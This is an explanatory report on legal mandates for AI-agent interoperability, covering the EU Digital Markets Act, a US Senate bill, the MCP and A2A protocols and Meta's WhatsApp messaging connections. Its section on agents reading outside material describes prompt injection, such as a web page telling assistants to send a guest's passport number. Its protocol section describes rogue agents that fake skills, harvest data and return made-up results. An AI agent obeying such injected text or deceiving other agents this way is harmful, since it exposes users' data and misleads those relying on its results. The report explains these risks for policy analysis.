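# Interoperability mandates for AI agents and their safety consequences

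## AI agents and the three kinds of interoperability a law can require

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions for a user, such as booking, buying or sending messages. Interoperability is the ability of products from different companies to exchange information and use each other's functions. An interoperability mandate is a legal duty to make that possible. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, imposes one on the largest messaging services. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open its Android operating system to rival AI assistants. That month the US Senate also received the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, or AI AGENT Act, a bill to open large online platforms to agents that users appoint. These mandates raise safety concerns because an agent often holds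 its user's passwords, messages and money, and a company that must connect its products to others has to admit software it didn't write.

### How an agent works

*Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, describes how AI agents developed from chatbots that answered questions into tools that can plan a series of tasks and coordinate with other agents. It uses the European Commission's definition of an agent as software that perceives and interacts with a virtual environment without a human directly controlling it. Three companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, held more than 84% of the world market in May 2026.

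At the centre of an agent sits a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot book anything. The provider, meaning the company or person that offers the agent and answers for how it is built and run, surrounds the model with other parts:

- instructions, which are standing text from the provider ("ask before you pay"), followed by the user's request;
- tools, which are pieces of software that each do one job, such as searching flights or reading a calendar;
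- memory, which carries facts about the user from one session to the next;
- permissions, which settle what accounts the agent may open and how much it may spend.

These parts run in a loop. The model writes a request for a tool, and an ordinary program carries it out and returns the result as text. The model then reads the result and writes its next request, until the agent finishes the task or gives up. Bostoen and Krämer (2025), in *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, a study for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, treat the code that runs this loop as the part on which agents compete. A provider can rent its model from another company but has to build the rest itself.

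An AI agent needs other companies' software for almost everything a user wants done. Bostoen and Krämer give the example of booking travel, which involves the phone's location, calendar, maps and browser, as well as outside services for search, sales and payment. Even waking to a spoken command or running in the background without draining the battery depends on functions that the operating system's maker controls. Any of these companies can refuse access, and some have a reason to refuse because they have their own agents to protect from competition.

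Reading other people's material also exposes the agent to attack. A language model receives the provider's instructions, the user's request, and whatever its tools bring back, such as a web page or an email, as one sequence of text. Training teaches the model to give more weight to the provider and the user, but no hard boundary inside the model separates commands from text it should only read. If a hotel's web page tells AI assistants to send the guest's passport number to some address, the model may do so. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in what a model reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. The text can arrive in something as ordinary as a calendar invitation, and *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (Bologa, 2026) proposes using a malicious one to test assistants that seek access to phones. Permissions limit the damage, since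 ordinary code can enforce a spending cap whatever the model writes, but an attacker who takes control of the model can still use everything the permissions allow.

### One trip, three providers

For example, a traveller who has to be in Lisbon on Thursday morning tells the agent on her phone, from provider A, to arrange the trip. Agent A reads her calendar, finds a dinner on Wednesday evening, and delegates the search for a late flight to a specialised booking agent from provider B. The booking agent sends the request to the airline's own agent, from provider C. The airline's agent offers a seat, the booking agent passes the offer back, and agent A pays.

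Senator Warner's office (2026) gives a similar example in its summary of the AI AGENT Act, naming travel booking among the uses of such agents. The example also fits *The Agentic Economy* (2025), in which Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues at Microsoft Research expect consumers to have "assistant agents" that deal directly with businesses' "service agents". Full automation of this kind is recent and uneven. Agents that complete a purchase had not reached the French market when the Autorité de la concurrence published its opinion.

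Several companies could stop the trip, and they would do it at different points.

*Device access* is an agent's use of operating-system functions, such as voice activation, reading the screen and controlling apps. Agent A needs the traveller's calendar to be useful, and the maker of the phone's operating system decides whether it gets it. A device-access mandate requires that maker to open such functions to provider A. The usual standard is equal treatment. Article 6(7) of the DMA requires the operating-system companies it covers to give outside providers, free of charge, the same features that are available to their own services. Very few companies could ever have this duty, because very few make operating systems. The mandate gives access to software that the traveller has chosen herself.

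*Platform access* is an agent's use of an online service, such as a shop or social network, on behalf of a user of that service. Suppose agent A also logs in to the traveller's account at a hotel site to move a reservation. The hotel site would have to admit the agent because one of its own customers sent it. A June 2026 discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* frames this as the user's right to appoint an agent that acts "on the same terms as a user", with no greater access than she has. That gives platform access a natural ceiling, since the traveller could have done by hand anything the agent does in her account. (She could not have done it a thousand times an hour, so the ceiling is less snug than it looks.)

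*Agent-to-agent interoperability* is the ability of agents from different providers to find each other, exchange messages and hand over tasks. Here providers B and C would have to accept requests from agents they did not build. Providers would owe this duty to one another, so the booking agent must take agent A's order, and the airline's agent must answer the booking agent. No customer account limits what the requesting agent can do. The traveller may never have heard of provider B, and the airline's agent receives only a message from another company's software, with a claim that the software is acting for someone. The messages can contain free text, so any of them could carry a prompt injection.

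Protocols such as MCP, which links agents to tools, and A2A, which links agents to one another, already make it technically possible for agents to connect, but companies may not allow it. Rothschild and colleagues distinguish "unscripted" communication, which the technology permits, from "unrestricted" communication, which depends on market structure and governance. Their example of a restriction is Meta, which in March 2025 gave businesses on Facebook and Instagram free service agents that only users of Meta's own platforms could reach. They call such closed arrangements "agentic walled gardens" and acknowledge that these have benefits, since the owner can filter out fraudulent agents and could insure users against mistakes. A mandate on agent-to-agent interoperability would partly open these systems to outside agents, and might remove some of the filtering.

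### Two hard cases

Some agents use no special interface. They read the screen as a person would, then click and type. According to Bostoen and Krämer, the agent prototypes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had shown by mid-2025 all worked this way, because it let them use websites made for humans without special permission. Such agents still seem to need a mandate, and they seem to fit within the three kinds of interoperability rather than form a fourth. On a phone, one app cannot normally press another's buttons unless the operating system allows it, so a clicking agent needs device access. The Commission's Android decision covers this function. Bologa lists simulated taps and typing among the 11 features that Google must open. The website or app that the agent operates has not agreed to this and may well object, since, as Rothschild and colleagues point out, a business that depends on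 advertising gains little from visitors who do not look at advertisements. Whether the business may block the agent is a question of platform access.

So a single tap can raise questions of both device access and platform access, depending on who can refuse it. Device access is at issue if the phone maker can refuse, and platform access if the airline can, even when the agent uses the same buttons as everyone else. An agent that runs a browser on its provider's own servers needs nothing from the phone maker, but the airline can still refuse it. A device-access mandate is awkward for lawmakers because it puts a duty on the maker of the operating system, yet can give agents a practical way into hundreds of apps whose owners were never party to the arrangement.

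The other difficult case is a chatbot that has itself become a platform. The Autorité de la concurrence sees the leading agents turning into "fully-fledged platforms", through which people reach outside services without leaving the agent. Its press release, *AI agents*, puts agents' share of traffic to shopping sites at under 5% now and suggests 20% to 25% by 2030. If agent A became such a platform, provider B might want agent A to send it booking tasks, which would be agent-to-agent interoperability. Or the traveller might want B's agent to enter her account with provider A, fetch the itineraries stored there and change her settings, which would be platform access.

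Existing and proposed laws have categories that could cover a chatbot as a platform. The Senate discussion draft counts providers of AI services among its "online providers", so a chatbot with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month would have a duty to admit users' agents. In the EU, the DMA defines a "virtual assistant" as software that processes demands, tasks or questions and uses them to give access to other services or control connected devices. Bostoen and Krämer think most agents would fit this category, though lawmakers wrote it with voice assistants in mind. Disputes over platform access also involve older kinds of service. Meta must keep WhatsApp accessible to competing chatbots while the Commission completes its investigation, as Digital Journal reported in *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). This is platform access because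 the user chooses to write to the rival chatbot, but Meta controls whether that chatbot can be reached on WhatsApp.

A company's role can therefore change from one transaction to the next. Provider A needs device access from the phone maker but may owe platform access to a competitor. The three kinds of interoperability classify duties, and a large provider could both owe these duties and benefit from them.

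### Data portability, open source and matching rules

Data portability is the right to take one's data out of a service, or have it sent to another. Article 6(9) of the DMA gives this right to users of the services it covers, free of charge and with continuous, real-time access. It would let the traveller switch from provider A to a competitor and bring along her past trips and her preference for aisle seats. Portability overlaps with interoperability when an agent only needs to read data, since a live feed of someone's calendar provides much the same information as permission to read it. But portability would not let the new agent change a flight, because that takes access to the booking itself, not just a copy. The Autorité de la concurrence asks companies for interoperability, so that outside agents can work with the services of large integrated firms, and for portability, so that users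 can switch agents without losing their history.

Open-source release means publishing a program's code so that anyone may inspect, run and modify it. A company can keep all its code secret and still interoperate, provided it documents the interface, the agreed form in which outside software sends requests and receives answers. The Senate discussion draft limits the required documentation to interfaces and states that platforms need not disclose source code. Publishing code also does not guarantee interoperability, because the airline could still refuse provider A's agent even if provider A published all of the agent's code.

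*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technical interoperability, in which systems connect, from regulatory interoperability, in which the rules of different countries overlap and agree. Mandates for agents concern the technical kind, although a provider that works in both the EU and the United States will also care about matching rules.

### Gatekeepers, and what remains to be decided

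The DMA is the main existing model for a mandate, and its most distinctive feature is how few companies it binds. It aims at "contestable" markets, meaning markets that rivals can enter and in which they can challenge the leading firm. Its duties fall only on gatekeepers: companies that the Commission has designated because businesses depend on their platforms to reach users. A gatekeeper must provide at least one of ten "core platform services", among them operating systems, search engines, messaging services and virtual assistants. The DMA presumes that a company qualifies if it meets three tests:

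- it had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the same service in at least three member states;
- the service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year;
- the service reached those user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

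A company above the thresholds can argue against designation, and the Commission can designate a company below them after a market investigation. The duties then apply to the services named in the decision, and the company has six months to comply.

In the Lisbon trip example, this model covers the maker of the phone's operating system. It probably does not cover provider B, which may be a firm of ten people, and an airline selling its own seats does not obviously provide a core platform service. A mandate confined to gatekeepers could therefore give agent A access to the calendar without requiring provider B or the airline to communicate with it. A mandate on every provider would fix that, but it would also require even a firm of ten people to accept messages from any agent that applies, including agents the firm has good reason to distrust.

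The effects of a mandate depend heavily on its conditions for access. Article 6(7) lets a gatekeeper take measures to protect the integrity of its system if they are strictly necessary, proportionate and duly justified. Lawmakers can also set eligibility conditions, such as registration with an authority or a certificate from an independent tester, that an outside agent must meet before it receives the access a mandate guarantees. Loose conditions let in dangerous agents, but strict ones can restore the incumbent's power to exclude, which the mandate was supposed to remove. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether to require device access, platform access or agent-to-agent interoperability, from which companies, and on what conditions.

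## How agents from different providers communicate today

An agent planning a trip to Lisbon might read a calendar and then hand the flight search to another company's agent. Two open protocols, which are published sets of rules for the form and order of messages, cover these tasks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent delegate a task to another. Companies adopt both protocols voluntarily.

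### Calling a tool through MCP

Without a shared protocol, each agent needs a separate connector for every service it uses. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) says MCP reduces the number of connectors from N × M to N + M. For 10 agents and 200 services, that means 210 connectors instead of 2,000.

In the terms of the Model Context Protocol (2026) overview, agent A is a "host", and the program through which the calendar company offers its tools is a "server". Inside the host, a component called a "client" handles the connection to each server. Reading the traveller's calendar then goes like this:

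1. The client can ask the server which versions and features it supports. Every server has to answer this request, but the client may skip it.
2. The client sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which sets out what inputs the tool needs. The calendar server might offer a tool called `list_events` that needs a start date and an end date.
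3. The host combines the lists from all its servers and gives them to the language model along with the traveller's request.
4. The model picks `list_events` and fills in Wednesday and Thursday. Ordinary code sends this to the server as a `tools/call` request.
5. The server runs the tool and returns the events, and the host passes them to the model.

If a call fails, the server can return an explanation that the model can act on. *Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that covers these calls, gives the example of a departure date in the past. The model then tries again with a later date. A server can also request something it needs before completing the call, such as the user's confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached.

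The July 28, 2026 version removed the opening handshake and the session that tied a series of requests together. Each request now includes the version number and client details, so any of the calendar company's machines can answer it. If a service has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, it returns an identifier that the model must include in the next call.

Anyone can run a server and write its tool descriptions, so the specification requires clients to distrust a server's notes on how its tools behave unless the server is trusted. Provider A decides which servers to trust. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call. MCP doesn't govern how an application uses its model or handles what the tools return, so nothing in the protocol would stop agent A from passing the traveller's calendar on to someone else.

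### Handing over a task through A2A

Unlike a calendar tool, which does one narrow thing when called, Provider B's booking agent has its own model and may ask questions or bring in other agents. The A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls such agents "opaque" because agent A can see what the booking agent offers and how far the task has progressed, but not its memory, tools or plans. This lets companies cooperate without exposing how their products work. However, as Lotfi and colleagues point out, it also means that agent A cannot check what the booking agent does with the task or any data it receives.

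Provider B begins by publishing an Agent Card, a machine-readable description of its agent's skills, address and login method. The card sits at a fixed path on provider B's website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, so any agent that knows the site can fetch it. A short card might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Provider B Flight Booker",
  "description": "Finds and books flights within Europe.",
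  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "(where the agent takes requests)",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "partnerLogin": {
      "httpAuthSecurityScheme": { "scheme": "Bearer" }
    }
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
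  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "find-flight",
      "name": "Find a flight",
      "description": "Finds the best fare for a route and date.",
      "tags": ["travel", "flights"]
    }
  ]
}
```

Every field in this card except `securitySchemes` is required. The card is valid without the optional field that names the company behind the agent. A digital signature, which would show who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since, is also optional.

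Agent A's model reads the free text under `skills` in agent B's card to decide whether to send it any work. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, advises treating the card's optional sample requests as closer to "product copy" than to documentation. This is sensible advice for provider B, but it also gives provider A a reason to read the card as it would an advertisement.

The protocol does not cover how agent A finds provider B's website. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) notes that the address might come from a curated registry or from someone typing it in by hand.

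Agent A then logs in. A2A supports five login methods: API keys, ordinary web logins, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect and mutual TLS, in which both machines present certificates. The sample card requires a bearer token, a secret string that anyone who holds it can use. The card specifies the kind of credential agent A needs, but provider B decides who gets one.

Agent A can now send its message: "Find a one-way flight to Lisbon on Wednesday, leaving after 21:00." A message consists of parts, each holding text, a file, a link to a file, or structured data. The booking agent can answer a simple request immediately, but for a flight search it opens a task, gives it an identifier, and reports progress using a fixed set of states.

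| Task state | What it could mean in the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The booking agent has acknowledged the request |
| Working | It is searching, or waiting for the airline's agent |
| Input required | It needs to know the departure airport |
| Authentication required | It needs a further login, perhaps to the traveller's frequent-flyer account |
| Completed | It has finished and reports success |
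| Failed | The search ended in an error |
| Canceled | The task stopped before completion, perhaps because the dinner moved |
| Rejected | The booking agent declined the task |

The last four states end the task, after which it accepts no more messages. A ninth value covers a task whose state is unknown. Agent A left out the departure airport, so the booking agent sets the task to "input required" and asks for it. The specification has an almost identical example, in which the agent responds to "Book me a flight" by asking for the origin and destination. Agent A sends the airport with the same task identifier, and the search continues.

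Agent A can follow the task by checking its status periodically, keeping a connection open, or giving the booking agent an address for updates. It can also ask to cancel the task, but the specification doesn't guarantee that this will work. The request may arrive too late if the booking agent has already bought a ticket.

The booking agent returns the result as an "artifact", A2A's term for what a task produces, which here would be an offer with a flight number and a price. To get the offer, the booking agent made its own request to the airline's agent, following the same steps of fetching a card, logging in, sending a message and waiting. It may also have used MCP to search its own database of fares. It doesn't have to include any of this in what it sends agent A.

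Agents that communicate over A2A can use a separate protocol, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), to authorise payments between them. Google Cloud and PayPal are working on AP2 together, and the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 60 organisations in payments and finance support it. A commerce protocol called UCP can use AP2's "mandates", which are customer permissions rather than legal duties to interoperate, to keep cryptographic evidence that a customer agreed to a purchase. If an agent books a ticket for a traveller, this evidence could help settle whether the traveller approved it, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had looked for a cheaper one.

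### What the protocols leave open

MCP and A2A specify how to format messages, ask what the other side offers, and log in, but they don't guarantee a connection. Under A2A, a request that doesn't state its version is treated as version 0.3, and an agent that supports only version 1.0 will return an error. As Ghumare explains, the agent's provider can prevent this by supporting both versions, but it has to choose to do so.

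A working connection doesn't establish that the booking agent is honest. Provider B wrote every claim on the agent's card, and A2A has no mechanism for checking them. Lotfi and colleagues found 11 security flaws that an attacker can exploit while obeying every rule of the protocol. According to their analysis, a rogue agent could advertise skills it lacks, collect confidential data and return made-up results without causing a protocol error. Signing the card would show that provider B promised "the best fare", but Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that a correctly signed card can still contain deceptive claims.

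An honest agent may also be bad at its job. The A2A Protocol specification describes a skill as something the agent "is likely to succeed at", and provider B estimates that likelihood. A task marked "completed" is one that the booking agent judges to be finished. To find out whether the booking agent missed a cheaper flight, agent A would have to repeat the search, which would remove most of the benefit of delegating it.

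Under A2A, each agent logs in only to the next agent in the chain. Agent A logs in to provider B's booking agent, which then logs in to the airline's agent. The airline can therefore confirm that the request comes from provider B's software, but not that a traveller authorised it or what she agreed to.

Agents can interpret the same request or term differently. A flight at 00:30 on Thursday would suit a traveller who wants to leave late on Wednesday, but an agent searching for "Wednesday, after 21:00" may exclude it. One company may call a ticket "refundable" when it returns the money, and another when it issues a voucher. A2A carries such terms as text or structured data, and the receiving model has to interpret them.

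A2A gives agents a shared vocabulary for tasks, including "completed" and "rejected", but not for flights. The Linux Foundation credits it with a "common semantic model". In the same press release, Luca Muscariello, an engineer at Cisco, calls it a "syntactic layer" and describes richer semantics as future work. Muscariello's description seems more accurate for a case involving flights.

Companies can fill these gaps themselves, with contracts, tests or lists of approved partners. An industry could also agree on what "refundable" means and define it in an A2A extension, which anyone can create to add structured fields to messages. But an extension helps only if both agents support it, so companies would still have to agree on which extensions to support.

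### Who governs the protocols and who uses them

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025, and Anthropic gave it MCP that December. Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. A2A moved there on August 17, 2026, joining MCP and three smaller projects: a format for giving agents instructions, a program for running agents, and a program for controlling their traffic.

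The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) counted 247 member organisations, with Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo among the newest. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) argues that direct competitors will only support a protocol together if none of them controls it. The foundation has an interest in saying so, but some evidence supports the claim. IBM merged its competing Agent Communication Protocol into A2A in August 2025, two months after Google gave up sole control of A2A.

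Older standards bodies mainly supply parts that agent protocols use. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, wrote the signature format that Agent Cards use and the convention of keeping such files at a fixed path. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) hosts a community group on agent protocols, though reports from such groups are not W3C standards. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC have a joint committee that writes standards for AI in general. Faveri and colleagues class standards, certifications and codes of conduct as "soft law", as distinct from the "hard law" of legislation and regulation, and by that division everything described in this paragraph and the two before it is soft law.

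Both protocols are still changing quickly. A2A reached its first stable version, 1.0, on March 12, 2026. Ghumare, who had published a guide to A2A the year before, wrote in August that almost every field-level detail in the 2025 guides was now wrong. The fifth version of MCP, from July 2026, broke software that relied on sessions. The MCP project now promises at least 12 months' notice before it removes a feature. Any law that named a protocol would have to allow for such changes.

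The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is very widely used. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described a fourfold rise during the year. Downloads are a poor measure of how many agents or people use the protocol, because automated systems repeatedly fetch the same package. In the release announcement, Honeycomb, a maker of software-monitoring tools, said that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries it receives each month. That figure is more informative, although it covers only one company.

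Figures on A2A's adoption are mixed. The number of organisations supporting it grew from about 50 at launch to more than 150 a year later, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built it into their cloud platforms. Huawei has made it the standard way for Celia, the assistant in its HarmonyOS operating system, to communicate with agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat, one of the first big apps to take part, is connecting to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers over A2A, so that users can ask the assistant to start a message or a call.

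But when Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains for Agent Cards, they found 310. That is about one in every 116,000.

Both findings can be right. A search of public websites would miss cards that companies keep on internal networks or share only with partners, and the Agentic AI Foundation describes uses in areas such as supply chains and finance, where companies tend to know whom they are dealing with. A2A seems to be working well for connecting agents whose owners have already agreed to connect them. An open web where agents find and hire strangers, as agent A did with provider B, barely exists yet.

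### Whether voluntary standards are enough

One could argue that a mandate is unnecessary because competitors have already agreed on common protocols, nobody has to pay for a custom connection any more, and a law would only slow things down. This argument has some merit. The Agentic AI Foundation traces A2A to the cost of rewriting the same integration code for every new supplier. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) likewise describes common protocols as a way to spare businesses that work. If two companies both want to connect and only the cost is stopping them, a free standard may be enough. Provider B presumably wants agent A's business, so no law has to force it to publish a card.

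The argument fails where one of the companies doesn't want to connect. Suppose the airline would rather have travellers use its own app, where it can sell them a hotel room as well. It could adopt A2A in full and still shut out provider B, in any of these ways:

- It could require a login and issue credentials only to its chosen partners.
- It could publish a card with few skills on it and keep the useful ones for a longer card, which A2A allows it to show only to agents that have logged in.
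- It could design a private extension and mark it as required, so that any agent without the extension gets an error.
- It could accept provider B's messages and set every task to "rejected".

MCP similarly allows a server to show different tools to different callers depending on their authorisation, and the list of tools may be empty. An airline could therefore give provider B an empty list and still comply with the specification.

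A company can refuse outside agents without breaking the protocols' rules, because the protocols only govern how companies communicate once they have decided to. Meta chose to keep its service agents closed to outsiders. The dispute over rival chatbots on WhatsApp is about whether Meta has to admit them, and a better message format wouldn't settle it. The 150 organisations behind A2A have expressed support for a standard, but that doesn't commit any of them to accepting a competitor's agent.

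Voluntary standards can't replace a mandate, but they reduce the number of cases in which one would make a difference and make it easier to carry out in the rest. If the law required every large platform to open up but no common protocol existed, each platform could publish its own interface, and a small provider would still have to write a separate connector for each.

A duty to connect would also limit the airline's freedom to turn away companies it hasn't vetted. It would be hard to tell from the messages alone whether the airline had a good reason to refuse, because a task it rejects for suspected fraud has the same state as one it rejects to keep out a competitor, and A2A doesn't require it to give a reason.

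## The messaging precedent: what the EU requires and what it has shown

The EU already requires one company to accept messages from its competitors' software and to justify any refusal. This duty, in Article 7 of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), took effect in March 2024. People choose the messaging app their friends use, so a new app's first users have nobody to message. Letting them write to users of a large app reduces this obstacle. The duty is the nearest thing to a trial of what would happen if agents had to accept tasks from other companies' agents.

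### What Article 7 requires

The article covers "number-independent interpersonal communications services", meaning services such as messaging, video calls and email that let people communicate without connecting to the public telephone-number system. The Commission has designated two, Meta's WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. It left out Gmail and Outlook.com, partly because email already runs on open standards (European Commission, *Commission Staff Working Document*, 2026).

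Meta has to open both services, free of charge, to any provider that asks and that offers such a service in the EU or intends to. Competitors have no matching duty. A small app can ignore WhatsApp altogether, or ask for only some of the functions on the legal list. Meta owes each function only if it provides that function to its own users. The European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability*, a summary page, gives the deadlines:

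| Functions | WhatsApp | Messenger |
|---|---|---|
| Text, images, voice messages, videos and files between two people | 7 March 2024 | 7 September 2024 |
| The same in group chats | 7 September 2025 | 7 September 2025 |
| Voice and video calls, including with groups | 7 September 2027 | 7 September 2027 |

Meta also has to publish a "reference offer", a document that sets out the technical details, the terms and the level of security. If a provider then makes a reasonable request, Meta has three months to get the functions working. The Commission can exceptionally extend the deadlines if a gatekeeper shows that it needs the time to make the connection effective and secure. It gave Meta an extension for Messenger.

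Users on both sides can choose whether to use the connection, and Meta may exchange only the personal data strictly necessary for it. The connection must also preserve the level of security Meta gives its own users, including end-to-end encryption, which allows only the sender's and recipient's devices to decrypt a message.

Finally, Meta may take necessary and proportionate measures to stop an outside provider from endangering the "integrity, security and privacy" of Meta's services. Article 6(7) sets the same test but mentions only integrity. A company that refuses to interoperate must therefore justify its refusal, which A2A does not require.

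### How WhatsApp connects to another app

There are two broad ways to join encrypted messaging services, according to Blessing and Anderson, in *One Protocol to Rule Them All?*, a survey of the problem from before the duty took effect. All the services can adopt one protocol, or each can publish an interface and let the others build a bridge to it. The DMA leaves the choice to the gatekeeper, and Meta decided that other apps should connect to its own system. Meta (2024) described the design in an engineering post the day before WhatsApp's first deadline. Suppose the traveller uses a small messaging app and wants to write to a colleague on WhatsApp:

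1. The small app's provider signs an agreement with Meta, based on the reference offer.
2. The traveller turns the feature on, and her app registers her with WhatsApp. She keeps the name or address that people see, and WhatsApp assigns her an internal identifier as well.
3. Her provider signs a digital token stating that the visible identifier is hers. WhatsApp checks the signature against keys that it fetches from the provider's server.
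4. Her app opens an encrypted connection to WhatsApp's servers and presents the token each time it connects.
5. The app encrypts her message and sends it, and WhatsApp's server passes it to her colleague, who must also have opted in. If she attaches a photo, it stays on her own provider's server, and the colleague's phone downloads it through a Meta relay.

For the encryption in step 5, Meta prefers the Signal Protocol, which WhatsApp already uses, but accepts another method if the provider can demonstrate the same guarantees. The direct connection in step 4 lets Meta run many of the spam and fraud checks it runs on its own users. Meta also considered letting a provider put its own server between its app and Meta's servers. This would spare the provider from implementing WhatsApp's protocol, but Meta would lose technical signals it uses to recognise spammers, and the extra server would have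 access to data on who writes to whom. Meta said it would expect to impose further requirements on any provider that chose this option.

Even with the direct connection, Meta does not make its usual encryption promise for these chats. It can keep that promise only when it controls the app at both ends, because an outside app could do anything with a message after decrypting it.

Meijer (2025), in *Open Letter to Meta*, objected to the non-disclosure agreements, proprietary interfaces and central control in Meta's plan, and called instead for XMPP, an open messaging standard on which WhatsApp's own protocol is based. The objection has force because competitors can reach WhatsApp's users only through infrastructure run by the company whose market power the law is meant to reduce. But Landis, Bietti and Park (2025), in *"Security vs. Interoperability" Arguments*, point out that competitors have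 historically had to negotiate a common standard before they could connect securely, and that letting the gatekeeper set the terms may avoid some of that difficulty.

### What researchers had warned about

Blessing and Anderson thought services could exchange encrypted messages, but they expected more trouble from everything around the encryption, starting with identity. A messaging company keeps a directory of its users' public keys, the codes others need to encrypt messages to them. A dishonest company could replace a user's key with its own and read the messages people send her. Once services connect, each user has to trust the other company's directory as well as her own company's. Public, auditable directories would expose such a swap, though only after it had happened. Garg and Elahi (2024) noted in *(P)KT-IEE* that nobody had yet investigated such directories for connected services,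 and set out to design them.

A correct key still doesn't show who a person is. WhatsApp identifies people by phone number, while the Swiss app Threema gives each user a random eight-character code. Blessing and Anderson asked whether WhatsApp could turn away a service that doesn't check its users' identities, and worried that allowing this would push other apps to abolish pseudonyms, which dissidents and abuse survivors need. WhatsApp's signed token proves that the traveller's provider vouches for her, but not that the provider has checked who she is.

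Spam is harder to stop between services because companies that can't read messages rely on metadata, such as how many messages an account sends and to whom. WhatsApp bans nearly 100 million accounts a year. Article 7 limits the exchange of personal data to what is strictly necessary. Blessing and Anderson warned that interpreting "strictly necessary" broadly could spread data about who talks to whom, while interpreting it narrowly could leave spam filters without the data they need. They also cited the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, which worried that someone could set up a fake messaging service with invented users and request access.

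Moderation depends heavily on users who report abuse. If a WhatsApp user reports someone on another app, WhatsApp has to pass the report on, perhaps with several earlier messages for context, and the other company needs a way to check that the report isn't forged. Within a single service, message franking solves this by attaching a cryptographic stamp to each message. The first version for connected services appeared in *Interoperable Symmetric Message Franking* (Ortega Pérez, Ristenpart and Len, 2025), 19 months after the law's first deadline for connecting WhatsApp to other apps.

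*The Security Vulnerabilities of Message Interoperability* (Schneier on Security, 2023) summarized the case against requiring interoperability, which was that overall security would likely fall to the level of the least secure connected platform. This prediction can be tested only once a fair number of platforms are connected.

### Two start-ups in two years

No outside provider connected for 20 months. BEREC (2025), the body of European telecoms regulators, reported in September 2025 that none had yet implemented interoperability with Meta, and gave several possible reasons. Article 7 covers only "end users", so an app can't use the connection to let businesses talk to WhatsApp customers, which is often how messaging services make money. Both users must be in the European Economic Area, and Meta estimates their locations from their IP addresses, which can give the wrong result. The law doesn't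 address using one account on several devices. Users had to find each other manually, and profile names and pictures did not carry across. That same month, Euroconsumers' *Reimagining interoperability* (2025) concluded that gatekeepers had complied formally but that little interconnection had resulted.

The first two services to connect to WhatsApp, the start-ups BirdyChat and Haiket, launched in November 2025. Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) named both services and described more than three years of work with European messaging services and the Commission. BirdyChat is for work, and the company says its users can start a chat with any WhatsApp user whose phone number they have, send photos and files, and use a work email address as their identity. Haiket centres on voice messages, which it transcribes as the user speaks. Meta had extended its reference offers to group chats in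 September 2025, but said groups would become available only once its partners were ready.

The Commission reviewed the whole DMA in April 2026. Its staff document said the two launches confirmed demand for interoperability, but that it was "too soon to draw conclusions" about Article 7's effects. The second finding is better supported, because the two start-ups' launches show only some demand, and the established messaging services that had expressed interest had still not connected. The document's account of Article 7 gives no usage figures. It also describes no security incidents, but this is weak evidence of safety, because the two services were small and had launched only five months earlier, so attackers had little reason to target them.

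The DMA also required the Commission to consider extending Article 7 to social networks. An outside contractor finished a study of this in December 2025, based on a technical review, interviews and a consumer survey in all 27 member states. The study looked at connecting one network's users to another's, and at letting outside companies offer services such as polls or content moderation on a large network. It found both technically feasible, with varying difficulty. Consumers were more interested in the outside services than in connected networks, while the companies and civil-society groups interviewed were less clear about what either would be for. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concluded that an extension would be premature, because connecting social networks is more complex than connecting messaging services, few people want it, and Article 7 hasn't applied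 for long enough to judge.

The second reason would count equally against copying Article 7 for agents now. But it is a reason to wait for evidence, and evidence about messaging is useful only to the extent that messaging resembles what agents do.

### Messages and agent tasks compared

Article 7 doesn't cover agents. BEREC proposes extending it to business users, but reads the legal definition as covering only exchanges among persons. That reading excludes messages between a machine and a person, such as those from a customer-service chatbot, and messages between machines, such as agent A's request to the booking agent for a flight to Lisbon. The difference already matters on WhatsApp, where BirdyChat's users have a right to connect under the DMA, but the Commission is using general competition law to challenge Meta's exclusion of rival chatbots.

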